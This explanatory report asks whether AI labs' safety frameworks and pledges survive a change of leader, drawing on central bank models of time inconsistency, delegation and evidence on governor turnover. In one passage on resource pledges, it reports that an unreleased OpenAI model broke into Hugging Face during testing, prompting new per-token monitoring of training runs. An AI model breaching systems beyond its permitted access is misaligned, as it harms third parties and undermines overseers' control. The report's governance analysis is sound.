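# Do AI lab safety commitments survive a change of leader?

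## What do AI labs promise, and what can a change of leader undo?

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will limit risks from its models. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have made many of these commitments since 2023, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), to hold back models they cannot make safe enough, and to spend money and computing power on safety work.

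Many of these promises depend on the founder or chief executive who made them, and that person can retire, fall out with the board or sell the company. The leading AI companies have gone through few such changes, so there is little direct evidence of what happens next. Economists have a much longer record on the related question of whether a central bank keeps its promise of low inflation once a new governor takes over.

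### Who holds power in an AI company

The title of founder carries no legal power. A founder's influence comes from shares, a board seat, and staff who joined because of the founder. The chief executive runs the company, including hiring and budgets, and normally decides whether to release a model. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders normally elect the board. A controlling shareholder, who holds most of the votes, can replace directors who resist, so the board can check the chief executive only as far as that shareholder allows. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary whose leaders answer to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

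Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns with a public purpose named in its charter, the founding legal document. This protects them legally if they put safety ahead of profit. However, the law does not specify how much profit to give up, so a new board could legally choose a different balance. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

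### What the companies have promised, and who can amend it

AI labs make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published company policies that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve also include provisions for revising the framework.

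OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place during development as well.

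Companies differ in who can amend their frameworks. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks decides. The chief executive can also decide without the panel, and appoints its members to one-year terms. The board may reverse a decision. A new chief executive at OpenAI would therefore inherit the power to amend the framework and could choose all the panel's members within a year. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the official who carries out the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. This means the trustees are consulted but can't veto changes, although they choose most of the board.

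OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. It requires managers to present material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", and the company to publish its reasons within 30 days. Here too, the directors' approval is not required.

Resource pledges are promises of money, staff or computing power. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A new leader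 looking for savings would notice such a large continuing expense. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides what resources the safety work gets. At Anthropic, the policy official is responsible for overseeing whether the work has enough. Both companies publish a changelog when they edit their frameworks, but a cut to the safety budget may never be made public.

Companies have also made commitments to governments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight, including having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find flaws before release, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The document sets no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for withdrawing, so in practice a company's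 management can stop complying. Governments change leaders too. The administration that collected the commitments left office in January 2025, and the document is now in an archive.

Finally, some companies have given safety powers to their boards. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) told the organisers of a summit in Paris that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. A power set out in a policy lasts only as long as the policy, while removing one from the company's charter usually takes a vote of directors and shareholders.

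Some promises have no document of this kind behind them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic did not change its framework, and still listed the July version as current on 2 December. That version leaves the company free to pause even where the framework does not require it. A successor could end a pause that rests on this freedom without amending the framework.

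### Kinds of leadership change

A change of leader means that the founder, chief executive or controlling owner leaves, is removed or is replaced. How the change happens affects what is at risk.

In a planned succession, the board and the outgoing leader choose the next leader in advance, often from people who already work under the existing policies. The old leader may keep a good deal of power. When Sundar Pichai replaced Larry Page as Alphabet's CEO in 2019, Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin kept enough votes to control the company.

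The effect of a forced removal on a safety commitment is harder to predict, because it depends largely on the reason. A board might dismiss a chief executive for neglecting safety or for letting it slow the business down, and the successor will know which. The removal may also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted him out then left the board.

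When a company is sold, the new owner never made the promise and can replace the chief executive, the board and the policies together. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was a sale of this kind. A change of leadership can be harder to date when a group of founders leaves, because they may leave over months or years without any dismissal or sale. The company then loses several of the people who knew why a promise took the form it did, and perhaps their votes as well.

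The departure of a safety chief is a lesser change of leader. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company moved safety work back into its research organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Such a departure can badly weaken a commitment, but Altman was still chief executive, and the power to amend the framework had not shifted to anyone else.

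### What it means for a commitment to survive

A commitment can survive a change of leader in four ways: its text remains in place, it keeps its money and staff, someone can still enforce it, and the company still follows it. It can easily survive in some of these ways but not others.

The text of a commitment is the easiest part to check, but it often changes under the same leader, so it is a poor guide to what a new leader has done. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, all of them under Amodei. Several made only small clarifications, but version 3.0, in February 2026, made a much larger change. Anthropic had earlier committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now sets out safety recommendations for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because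 a careful company that stopped alone might let careless ones take the lead.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, also with no change of chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but the new version allowed it to release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework requires OpenAI to judge that such an adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce it, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again. So when a lab amends a policy a year after a new leader arrives, the old leader might have amended it anyway.

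A company can also leave a written commitment in place after dissolving the team behind it. OpenAI's 2023 announcement that it would give a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team was still on its website after it dissolved the team in 2024. A more recent case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, while the Preparedness Framework stayed in force. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for these risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

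The staff may well remain in this case, but enforcement is a harder question because it is less clear who now has the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI kept to its commitments at least once after the reorganisation. In August it paused work on its next model, Astra, because the model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Enforcement power can go unused for years, which makes it hard to judge how effective it is. A board committee that has never delayed a release might be weak, or might never have had reason to delay one. It helps to know who appoints the enforcer, because if the new leader does, the power may remain in the written rules but be of little use.

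Conduct matters most and is the hardest to observe. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on how far their publicly disclosed behaviour matched the eight promises of 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores probably understate compliance somewhat, because a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score badly. Still, they show a wide gap between what the companies promised and what they visibly did, though the text of the promises had not changed.

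### Why compare AI companies with central banks

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve or the Bank of England, is the public institution that manages a country's money, mainly by setting short-term interest rates. Its head is usually called the governor, and in many countries the governor sits on a committee that votes on rates.

Central bank independence is freedom from political control over these decisions. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) describes its several parts. One is the power to choose the goal. The British government sets the Bank of England's 2% inflation target, whereas the Federal Reserve chose the same figure itself, under an instruction from Congress to keep prices stable. Another is job security. Where the law protects governors strongly, a government can dismiss one only for a stated cause, such as corruption or inability to do the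 job. The governor of the Bank of Finland lost his post in 1983 because of chronic alcoholism.

Economists distinguish a central bank's legal independence, meaning its protection on paper, from the independence it has in practice. Under Argentine law, a president could remove the bank's governor only for misconduct or neglect of duty and with the consent of a commission. In January 2010, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed the governor, Martín Redrado, without the commission's consent after he refused to use the bank's reserves to pay foreign debt. He went to court, and resigned three weeks later.

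The comparison with AI companies is useful because people in power are often tempted to break a promise of low inflation. Lower interest rates tend to raise spending and employment fairly soon, but prices rise later, perhaps after an election. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model before its safeguards are ready gets the revenue at once, while the harm may come later or fall on other people.

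Researchers also have far more evidence about central banks than about AI companies. Many countries have replaced their governors many times, and researchers can compare when each one left, and often why, with regularly published inflation figures. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 after disagreements over policy. Inflation there averaged 14% in 2017–18 and reached 63% in 2022–23. One country proves little, since other things were happening in those years, but EconoFact also compares 150 countries from 2000 to 2023. Those with more effective governments tended to have lower inflation, even after allowing for how much legal independence their central banks had. Nobody can yet run a similar test on AI companies, because they have had only a handful of changes of leader and publish no regular figure for the risk their models pose.

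## Why would a new leader break a promise that the old one meant?

The simplest reason is that the new leader has different aims. But a promise can also fail when the aims stay the same, because some promises are best to make today even though the leader will later have reason to break them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. People who foresee it doubt the promise from the start, which can do harm even if the leader would have kept it.

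*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, and people who believed this would build elsewhere. But once houses are standing, protecting them is the better choice. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. An inventor does the work because the government promises a period of exclusive rights, but once the invention exists, everyone else would gain if the government cancelled those rights.

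In both examples, the promise matters most before it has to be kept, while people are deciding what to build or invent. A policymaker with discretion, which economists define as making whatever choice looks best at the time, later takes those decisions as given. Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers are competent and that everyone agrees on the goal, and wrote that the case against discretion does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil". Nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of that later choice affected what they did earlier. A successor starts in this position, because the predecessor's promise has already had its good effects and only the burden of keeping it is left.

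### A worked example with inflation

Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and produce more. In its simplest form:

y = π − πᵉ

Here y is output compared with its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that the public expected. The leader of the central bank dislikes inflation but would also like output to be above normal by an amount k. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why a well-meaning leader might want this: income taxes and unemployment benefits can lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole. The leader tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

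L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Lambda (λ) is the weight the leader gives to output compared with inflation. Misses are squared, so a large miss counts much more than a small one.

The public forms its expectation first. The leader then chooses inflation, taking πᵉ as fixed. Replacing y with π − πᵉ gives L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)². The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

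The public knows the leader's aims and can work this out too, so it expects the inflation that the leader will in fact choose. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π(1 + λ) = λπ + λk, which simplifies to:

π = λk

Since nobody is surprised, output stays at its normal level. The leader's wish for extra output has produced inflation of λk and nothing else.

Suppose that k = 2 and λ = 1. Inflation is then 2 and the loss is 4. If the leader could promise zero inflation and be certain to keep the promise, the loss would be only 2. But when the public expects zero, the leader's best choice is inflation of 1, which raises output by 1 and cuts the loss to 1. Everyone can see this temptation, so a bare promise of zero inflation convinces nobody. (These numbers only illustrate the mechanism and don't describe a real economy.)

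### The cost of not knowing who comes next

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing what economists call a "conservative" central banker, someone who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. If the banker's λ, the weight on employment, is 0.25 instead of society's 1, inflation falls from 2 to 0.5. Society's loss, still measured with λ = 1, falls from 4 to about 2.1.

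The disadvantage is that a conservative leader does less to offset sudden shocks. If a rise in oil prices cuts output by 1, a leader with λ = 1 offsets half the fall, while one with λ = 0.25 offsets only a fifth. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but limited weight on inflation.

Now suppose that the conservative leader is about to leave, and the public thinks the successor is equally likely to have λ = 1 or λ = 0.25. By the formula above, a successor with λ = 1 would choose inflation of 0.5(πᵉ + 2), and a conservative one 0.2(πᵉ + 2). The public expects the average:

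πᵉ = 0.35(πᵉ + 2), so πᵉ = 0.7 / 0.65 ≈ 1.08

If the successor turns out to be conservative, inflation is 0.2 × 3.08, or about 0.62. The public expected much higher inflation when it agreed wages, so labour is expensive and output falls by about 0.46. Both inflation and output are worse than before, even though this successor has exactly the same aims as the old leader.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Society's loss |
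|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Public believes a promise of zero, leader breaks it | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Leader with λ = 1, known in advance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Conservative leader, known in advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Public unsure, successor is conservative | 1.08 | 0.62 | −0.46 | 3.22 |
| Public unsure, successor has λ = 1 | 1.08 | 1.54 | +0.46 | 2.37 |

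In the last two rows, the successor who abandons the old policy has better first results than the one who continues it, because a public that half expected low inflation is easier to surprise. Anyone judging the two on their first year would pick the wrong one. But the output lost to doubt shrinks quickly as the succession becomes more predictable. If the public thinks a conservative successor is 90% likely, and gets one, output falls by only about 0.08.

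Doubt about whether a successor will keep a promise matters even if every possible successor has the same aims. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models central bankers who always keep their own promises but can't bind their successors, each of whom drops the old plan and makes a new one. In the model, a central bank can hold down expected inflation after a jump in costs by promising a long, mild recession. Once the jump has passed, the rest of the recession brings no further benefit, so a new central banker cancels it.

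Schaumburg and Tambalotti's main finding, a fairly encouraging one, is that most of the benefit of commitment comes at quite low levels of credibility. When a central banker's plan lasted two years on average, the economy responded to a shock, while the plan stayed in place, almost as it would under a permanent promise. When the average was only six months, keeping inflation near its best path required a much deeper recession. They compare that case to Paul Volcker, who took over a Federal Reserve with little credibility on inflation and accepted a painful loss of output to restore it.

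### How far reputation helps

When a leader breaks a promise, people may not believe the next promise. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public trusts the central bank until it breaks its word, and then for one period expects the inflation it would expect from a bank that had made no promise. The bank's leader weighs the immediate gain from surprise inflation (the "temptation") against the later harm from lost trust (the "enforcement").

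In the example with λ = 1, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces the loss by 1 today and raises it by 2 in the next period. A leader who weights the next period at least half as much as the present one will keep the promise. Barro and Gordon used a slightly different loss, in which the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation always slightly outweighs the later loss, so the best promise a leader will keep is a low positive rate. If the leader values the next period at 90% of the present one, that rate is about a nineteenth of inflation under discretion.

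A promise can weaken before the leader changes, because reputation is a weaker reason to keep it for a leader who expects to leave. If everyone knows when the game will end, a leader has nothing to lose by cheating in the last period. The public expects this, so the leader has no reason to behave well in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. An uncertain end date does less damage, but in the model a higher chance of the game ending has the same effect as greater impatience. For example, a leader might give the next period a weight of 0.9 but have an even chance of losing the job before then. If the leader doesn't care what happens after that, the effective weight is 0.45, just below the 0.5 that the promise needs.

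The model also depends on an assumption about how long the public stays distrustful. Barro and Gordon acknowledged that they had no good way to choose this length of time, and different choices give different levels of inflation. They left out differences between policymakers' aims, so their model can't show whether a successor inherits trust or must earn it again.

### Designs that do not rely on one person

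A leader who expects to be tempted to break a promise can try to remove the choice in advance. In *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, Kovner (2026) compares an independent central bank to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast. Politicians hand decisions on interest rates to a body they don't control from day to day. This is an example of delegation, which means giving a decision to a person or body whose aims or incentives make the promise easier to keep.

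In Rogoff's version of delegation, inflation stays low only because the conservative central banker cares about keeping it low, so the next appointment can undo the effect.

Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) attached the incentive to the job by making the central banker's rewards fall as inflation rises. With a penalty of t for each point of inflation, the leader in the worked example chooses inflation of λk − t instead of λk. If λ = 1 and k = 2, a penalty of 2 brings inflation down to zero, and the leader still offsets half of any shock to output, as society would want. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) found that a suitably low inflation target can have the same effect.

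A contract of this kind can outlast the person who first signs it, but it doesn't suit every successor. A penalty of 2 is right for a leader with λ = 1, but under the same contract a conservative leader with λ = 0.25 would push inflation down to −1.5, so prices would fall. Whoever appoints the next leader may have to adjust the contract, which gives them a chance to weaken it.

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a design that allows for emergencies. The government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to override or dismiss that person at a cost. Suppose the public expects inflation of 0.5 and the government has λ = 1. Taking over would reduce the government's loss by about 0.56 in normal times and by about 2.7 after a shock that cuts output by 3. If an override costs 1, the government leaves the central banker alone in normal times but would step in after the shock unless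 the central banker did more to support output. The arrangement protects a successor at the central bank as well as the first appointee, provided that overrides stay costly when the government changes.

### Who can undo the design?

These designs work only if somebody outside the central bank leaves the arrangement alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the temptation. In the worked example, once the public has agreed wages on the basis of zero inflation, the government can reduce its loss from 2 to 1 by waiving the central banker's penalty, the same gain it would have made by breaking its own promise.

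McCallum also denied that a central bank without a binding commitment must produce too much inflation. He argued that it can respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low if its leaders choose to. He may well be right, but a change of leader puts a policy at risk if it depends on its leaders' good sense. He still favours central bank independence, arguing in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010) that protection from daily political pressure lets a bank give more weight to inflation, which rises only a year or two after a cut in interest rates.

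One reply to McCallum is that undoing a delegation has a cost. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, tested this by adding such a cost to the model. The government announces a penalty for inflation, and pays more the further it later departs from that announcement. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the result, which in the notation used here is:

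π = λk / (1 + φ(1 + λ)²)

The number φ (phi) measures how hard it is to change the announced terms. With λ = 1 and k = 2, inflation is 2 if φ is 0, 0.4 if φ is 1, and about 0.1 if φ is 5. It reaches zero only if φ is infinite. So making the arrangement hard to undo helps a great deal, but can't make the promise perfect.

Jensen also found that this cost can weaken the effect of reputation. Without delegation, the government in the example keeps a promise of zero inflation if it gives the next period a weight of at least 0.5. With delegation and φ = 1, the weight has to be at least 0.83, because losing the public's trust leads to inflation of only 0.4 instead of 2, so the government loses less by breaking its promise. A partial safeguard therefore limits the damage from a broken promise, but can also make the government more willing to break it.

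Other economists think Jensen was too pessimistic. Rotondi argues that Jensen ignored the central banker's own reputation. If the public trusts the central banker to keep inflation low whatever the government does, a high but finite cost of changing the terms can be enough. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, a later paper, shows that a government can sometimes reach zero inflation by announcing one incentive scheme and implementing another, even when it is too impatient to get there without delegation.

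Delay can also protect a promise, because a surprise works only while people are tied to their old decisions. Persson and Tabellini, according to Rotondi, replied to McCallum that changing the institution needs to be difficult only for as long as existing wage agreements last. After that, people can take the change into account. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott had similarly proposed that Congress pass simple policy rules that would take effect only after two years. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that the political institutions of Western democracies already make a delegation slow or unrewarding to renegotiate, and sometimes impossible. Their example of a credible delegation is the European Central Bank.

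Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that an institution is hard to undo when an audience can see the breach and will punish it. A politician who breaks a promise about policy can say that people misunderstood it. Dismissing a central banker is much harder to explain away and tends to make the front pages. Voters may then turn against the government, and investors may move their money abroad. The audience varies with the institution. Few voters follow a technical target for the money supply, so only a small group of specialists is likely to object when a government abandons one.

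Publishing the contract also has limits, because a government could privately reward a central banker for ignoring it, an objection that Rotondi attributes to Obstfeld and Rogoff. McCallum's basic point still holds despite these replies, since someone can nearly always undo a delegation. But the promise is more likely to hold when undoing the delegation is slow, public and expensive.

### The same temptation at an AI company

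An AI company may be tempted to release a model before a promised safeguard is ready because a rival has released its own. By then the promise may already have attracted careful staff and reassured customers, while waiting loses revenue now. A new chief executive might give in even if they care as much about safety as the founder did. Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026 under the same chief executive who had made it. If employees and governments doubt the next leader, some employees may leave and some governments may press for stricter rules before that leader has decided anything. A successor who keeps the promise then loses revenue by waiting and still isn't trusted. Rogoff's remedy is to choose a safety-minded successor, but it lasts only as long as that person does. Tying executives' pay to finished safeguards would be closer to Walsh's contract, and a safety committee that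 the board could overrule only in public would be closer to Lohmann's override. McCallum's objection applies to all of these, because if the board can quickly rewrite the pay scheme or dissolve the committee, neither is binding. The pressure to break the promise may also be stronger than in the model, since a central bank has no competitor issuing the same currency.

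## What happens to policy and credibility when a central bank governor is replaced?

In theory, a new governor can push up inflation by having different aims, or just by leaving the public unsure what those aims are. Economists have tested this against real successions since the early 1990s and found that most do little harm. But inflation tends to rise when a government replaces a governor for political reasons, and trust in the central bank suffers most when the new governor also rejects the usual ways of controlling inflation.

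### Counting changes of governor

The simplest measure is the governor turnover rate, the average number of changes of governor per year. A rate of 0.25 means that governors last four years on average. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) used it to measure independence in practice, not only on paper, in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989.

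Cukierman and colleagues reasoned that a government that often picks a new governor has many chances to pick an obedient one. Governors who expect to leave before the government does also have little reason to start policies that bring benefits only after the next election. Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so they expected independence to suffer seriously once turnover passed a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year.

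Governor turnover varied widely between countries. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years, or 0.03 times a year, while Argentina's governors lasted about 13 months, or 0.93 changes a year. No rich country had a rate above 0.2, but more than half of the developing countries did. The law explained little of this variation. Argentine governors had a legal term of four years, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed.

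Developing countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as the share of its value that money lost in a year, π / (1 + π), so that a few extreme cases wouldn't dominate the results. On this measure, 100% inflation counts as 0.5 because it halves the value of money. Each additional change of governor per year was associated with an increase of 0.28. If a developing country with 10% inflation went from replacing its governor every four years to every two, this pattern would suggest inflation of about 19%.

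Cukierman and colleagues found no link between governor turnover and inflation in rich countries, where turnover was low everywhere and legal independence was the better guide to inflation. Iceland had both the fewest changes of governor and the highest inflation in the group. Low turnover is hard to interpret because a governor may last for decades by never resisting the government, which the researchers suspected had happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. For the same reason, a chief executive's long tenure at an AI company doesn't show whether the company is keeping its promises.

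They also compared how long governors served with the length of their legal terms. In developing countries, the ratio of the two predicted inflation on its own but added nothing once they controlled for turnover. How often governors changed seemed to matter more than whether they left before their terms ended.

### Which comes first, inflation or turnover?

High inflation can itself lead to a governor's replacement. The public blames the central bank, which loses authority, and this makes it easier for the government to replace the governor. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover in one decade helped to predict inflation in the next, after allowing for past inflation, and that inflation helped to predict later turnover, after allowing for past turnover. A country with 100% inflation in one decade could expect about 0.27 more changes of governor per year in the next than a country with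 stable prices and the same past turnover, or roughly one extra change every four years. They called this a vicious circle, but thought that turnover also had an effect of its own.

Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, concluded that governor turnover is a poor indicator of central bank independence. They collected the terms of governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and estimated what made a replacement more likely in a given year. Higher inflation, elections, political instability and having served more of the term all made it more likely. After they accounted for inflation's effect on turnover, turnover no longer had a statistically significant link with inflation across countries.

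Cukierman and colleagues had tried to solve the same problem by using figures from the previous decade to predict turnover, and relating only the predicted part to inflation. The link became stronger. But a badly governed country may have high inflation and frequent dismissals decade after decade, in which case the older figures don't remove the problem. The later result is probably the better guide, though it doesn't show that replacing a governor is harmless. A bare count doesn't distinguish between a retirement, a scandal and a political dismissal, so it could easily hide an effect that only one of them has.

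### Separating political exits from routine ones

Timing is one way to tell these events apart. *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) looked at how often a governor was replaced within six months of a change of government, since a new government may want its own person in the job. Timing is an imperfect sign, because a governor's term may happen to end soon after an election, and a government can also dismiss a governor in the middle of its own time in office. This measure would not include President Erdoğan's three dismissals between 2019 and 2021, because the government of Türkiye did not change.

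Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, examined separately whether the old governor left early, which may mean the government removed someone who challenged it, and whether the new governor was an ally of the government. Both kinds of turnover raised inflation, while routine replacements at the end of a term did not. This helps explain why the raw count of governor changes works so badly, since in many countries most of those changes are routine.

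### Sorting 132 changes of governor

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It covers 132 changes of governor between 2000 and 2024 in 11 advanced economies and 17 emerging markets, counting the euro area as one economy.

They looked for politically motivated transitions, those a government made to change policy or install an ally. They first classed a change as routine if it followed clear rules and news reports at the time mentioned neither displeasure with the old governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three then independently read the news about each remaining case. They classed a change as routine if they agreed that a personal scandal explained it, and as political otherwise.

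Some cases were easy to classify. In Argentina in 2015, the incoming president, Mauricio Macri, said the governor was not qualified for the post and nominated a replacement. India's 2016 case took more judgement. Raghuram Rajan left at the end of his three-year term, but for two decades every governor had received a two-year extension, and Rajan had just been through weeks of public attacks. Bolhuis and colleagues counted his departure as political. They did not count the Swiss governor's resignation in 2012, which followed his wife's purchase of dollars shortly before a major exchange-rate decision.

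They classified 50 of the 132 changes as political. These made up 5 of the 39 changes in advanced economies and 45 of the 93 in emerging markets.

After political transitions, 30% of the new governors came from inside the central bank, compared with 52% after routine changes. Fifteen of the 50 new governors belonged to a political party when they took office, compared with four of the 82 appointed in routine changes. The governors who left in political transitions had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

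Bolhuis and colleagues also classified the new governors as orthodox or unorthodox. An orthodox governor relies on conventional tools such as short-term interest rates, follows a rule or target, and avoids financing the government. An unorthodox governor is more willing to experiment, for example with direct lending programmes, and to help the government with its borrowing. Most new governors were orthodox, even after a political transition. Unorthodox governors took over in 18 of the 50 political transitions, compared with 10 of the 82 routine ones.

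### What happened after a political transition

Inflation may rise after a new governor arrives because it is rising everywhere. To account for this, Bolhuis and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one country after an event with the change over the same months in countries where the event did not happen. If inflation rises by three points after a political transition and by two points elsewhere, the estimated effect is one point.

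Bolhuis and colleagues chose comparison countries that had not recently changed governor, so that the effects of an earlier change would not distort the results. They also allowed for recent movements in inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. They left out Venezuela and Ukraine altogether, as well as political transitions during wars, under pegged exchange rates or while a country was receiving short-term IMF assistance. They followed each country for two years after the announcement.

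Short-term interest rates fell after political transitions, both in money terms and after subtracting expected inflation. Inflation and expected inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a while. Forecasts of the government's budget balance hardly moved, so looser public spending is unlikely to explain the extra growth. This pattern looks very much like the temptation in Barro and Gordon's model. Interest rates, inflation, expected inflation and growth did not shift notably in these ways after routine changes of governor.

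The effects depended heavily on who the successor was. Under an unorthodox new governor, interest rates began to fall after about six months and inflation began to rise after about nine. Interest rates also fell under an orthodox new governor, mostly in the second year, but the effect on inflation was too small to distinguish from zero. So even orthodox successors tended to give the government some of the lower interest rates it presumably wanted.

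The method requires monthly data, but forecasters report their long-term expectations only two to four times a year, so Bolhuis and colleagues used synthetic controls for those expectations. For each change of governor, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of other countries, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matched the country before the change. Any gap that opened afterwards was their estimate of the effect.

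Two years after a political transition with an unorthodox successor, forecasters' expectations of inflation five years ahead had risen by about one percentage point more than in the comparison group. Forecasters did not expect any lasting gain in growth in return. Inflation expectations did not rise after a routine change, or after a political transition with an orthodox successor.

Expectations were also less steady under unorthodox political appointees. Bolhuis and colleagues looked at how forecasters reacted when a monthly inflation figure was higher than they had predicted. If people trust a central bank, one bad figure shouldn't much change what they expect in three years' time. Under these governors, a surprise of one point raised three-year expectations by 0.20 points, more than three times as much as under governors who had arrived routinely. The main results from Bolhuis and colleagues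 were:

| | Routine change | Political, orthodox successor | Political, unorthodox successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of governor in the data | 82 | 32 | 18 |
| Short-term interest rates | No notable change | Fell, mainly in year two | Fell from about month six |
| Inflation | No notable change | No clear change | Rose from about month nine |
| Effect of a one-point inflation surprise on three-year expectations | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
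| Five-year-ahead inflation expectations, relative to comparison countries | No change | No change | Up about 1 point |

Forecasters also expected politically appointed governors to respond less to inflation. For each extra percentage point of inflation they predicted, they predicted interest rates 0.73 points higher under a routinely appointed governor and about 0.5 points higher under a political appointee.

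### How far to trust these results

The one-point rise is a median from at most 18 cases, and Bolhuis and colleagues give no margin of error for it. A bigger worry is that the label "unorthodox" may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain. They used a language model to collect newspaper articles about each governor from their whole term, and journalists are more likely to call a governor unorthodox once inflation has got out of hand. The political label has less of this problem because it relies on news from around the time of the announcement.

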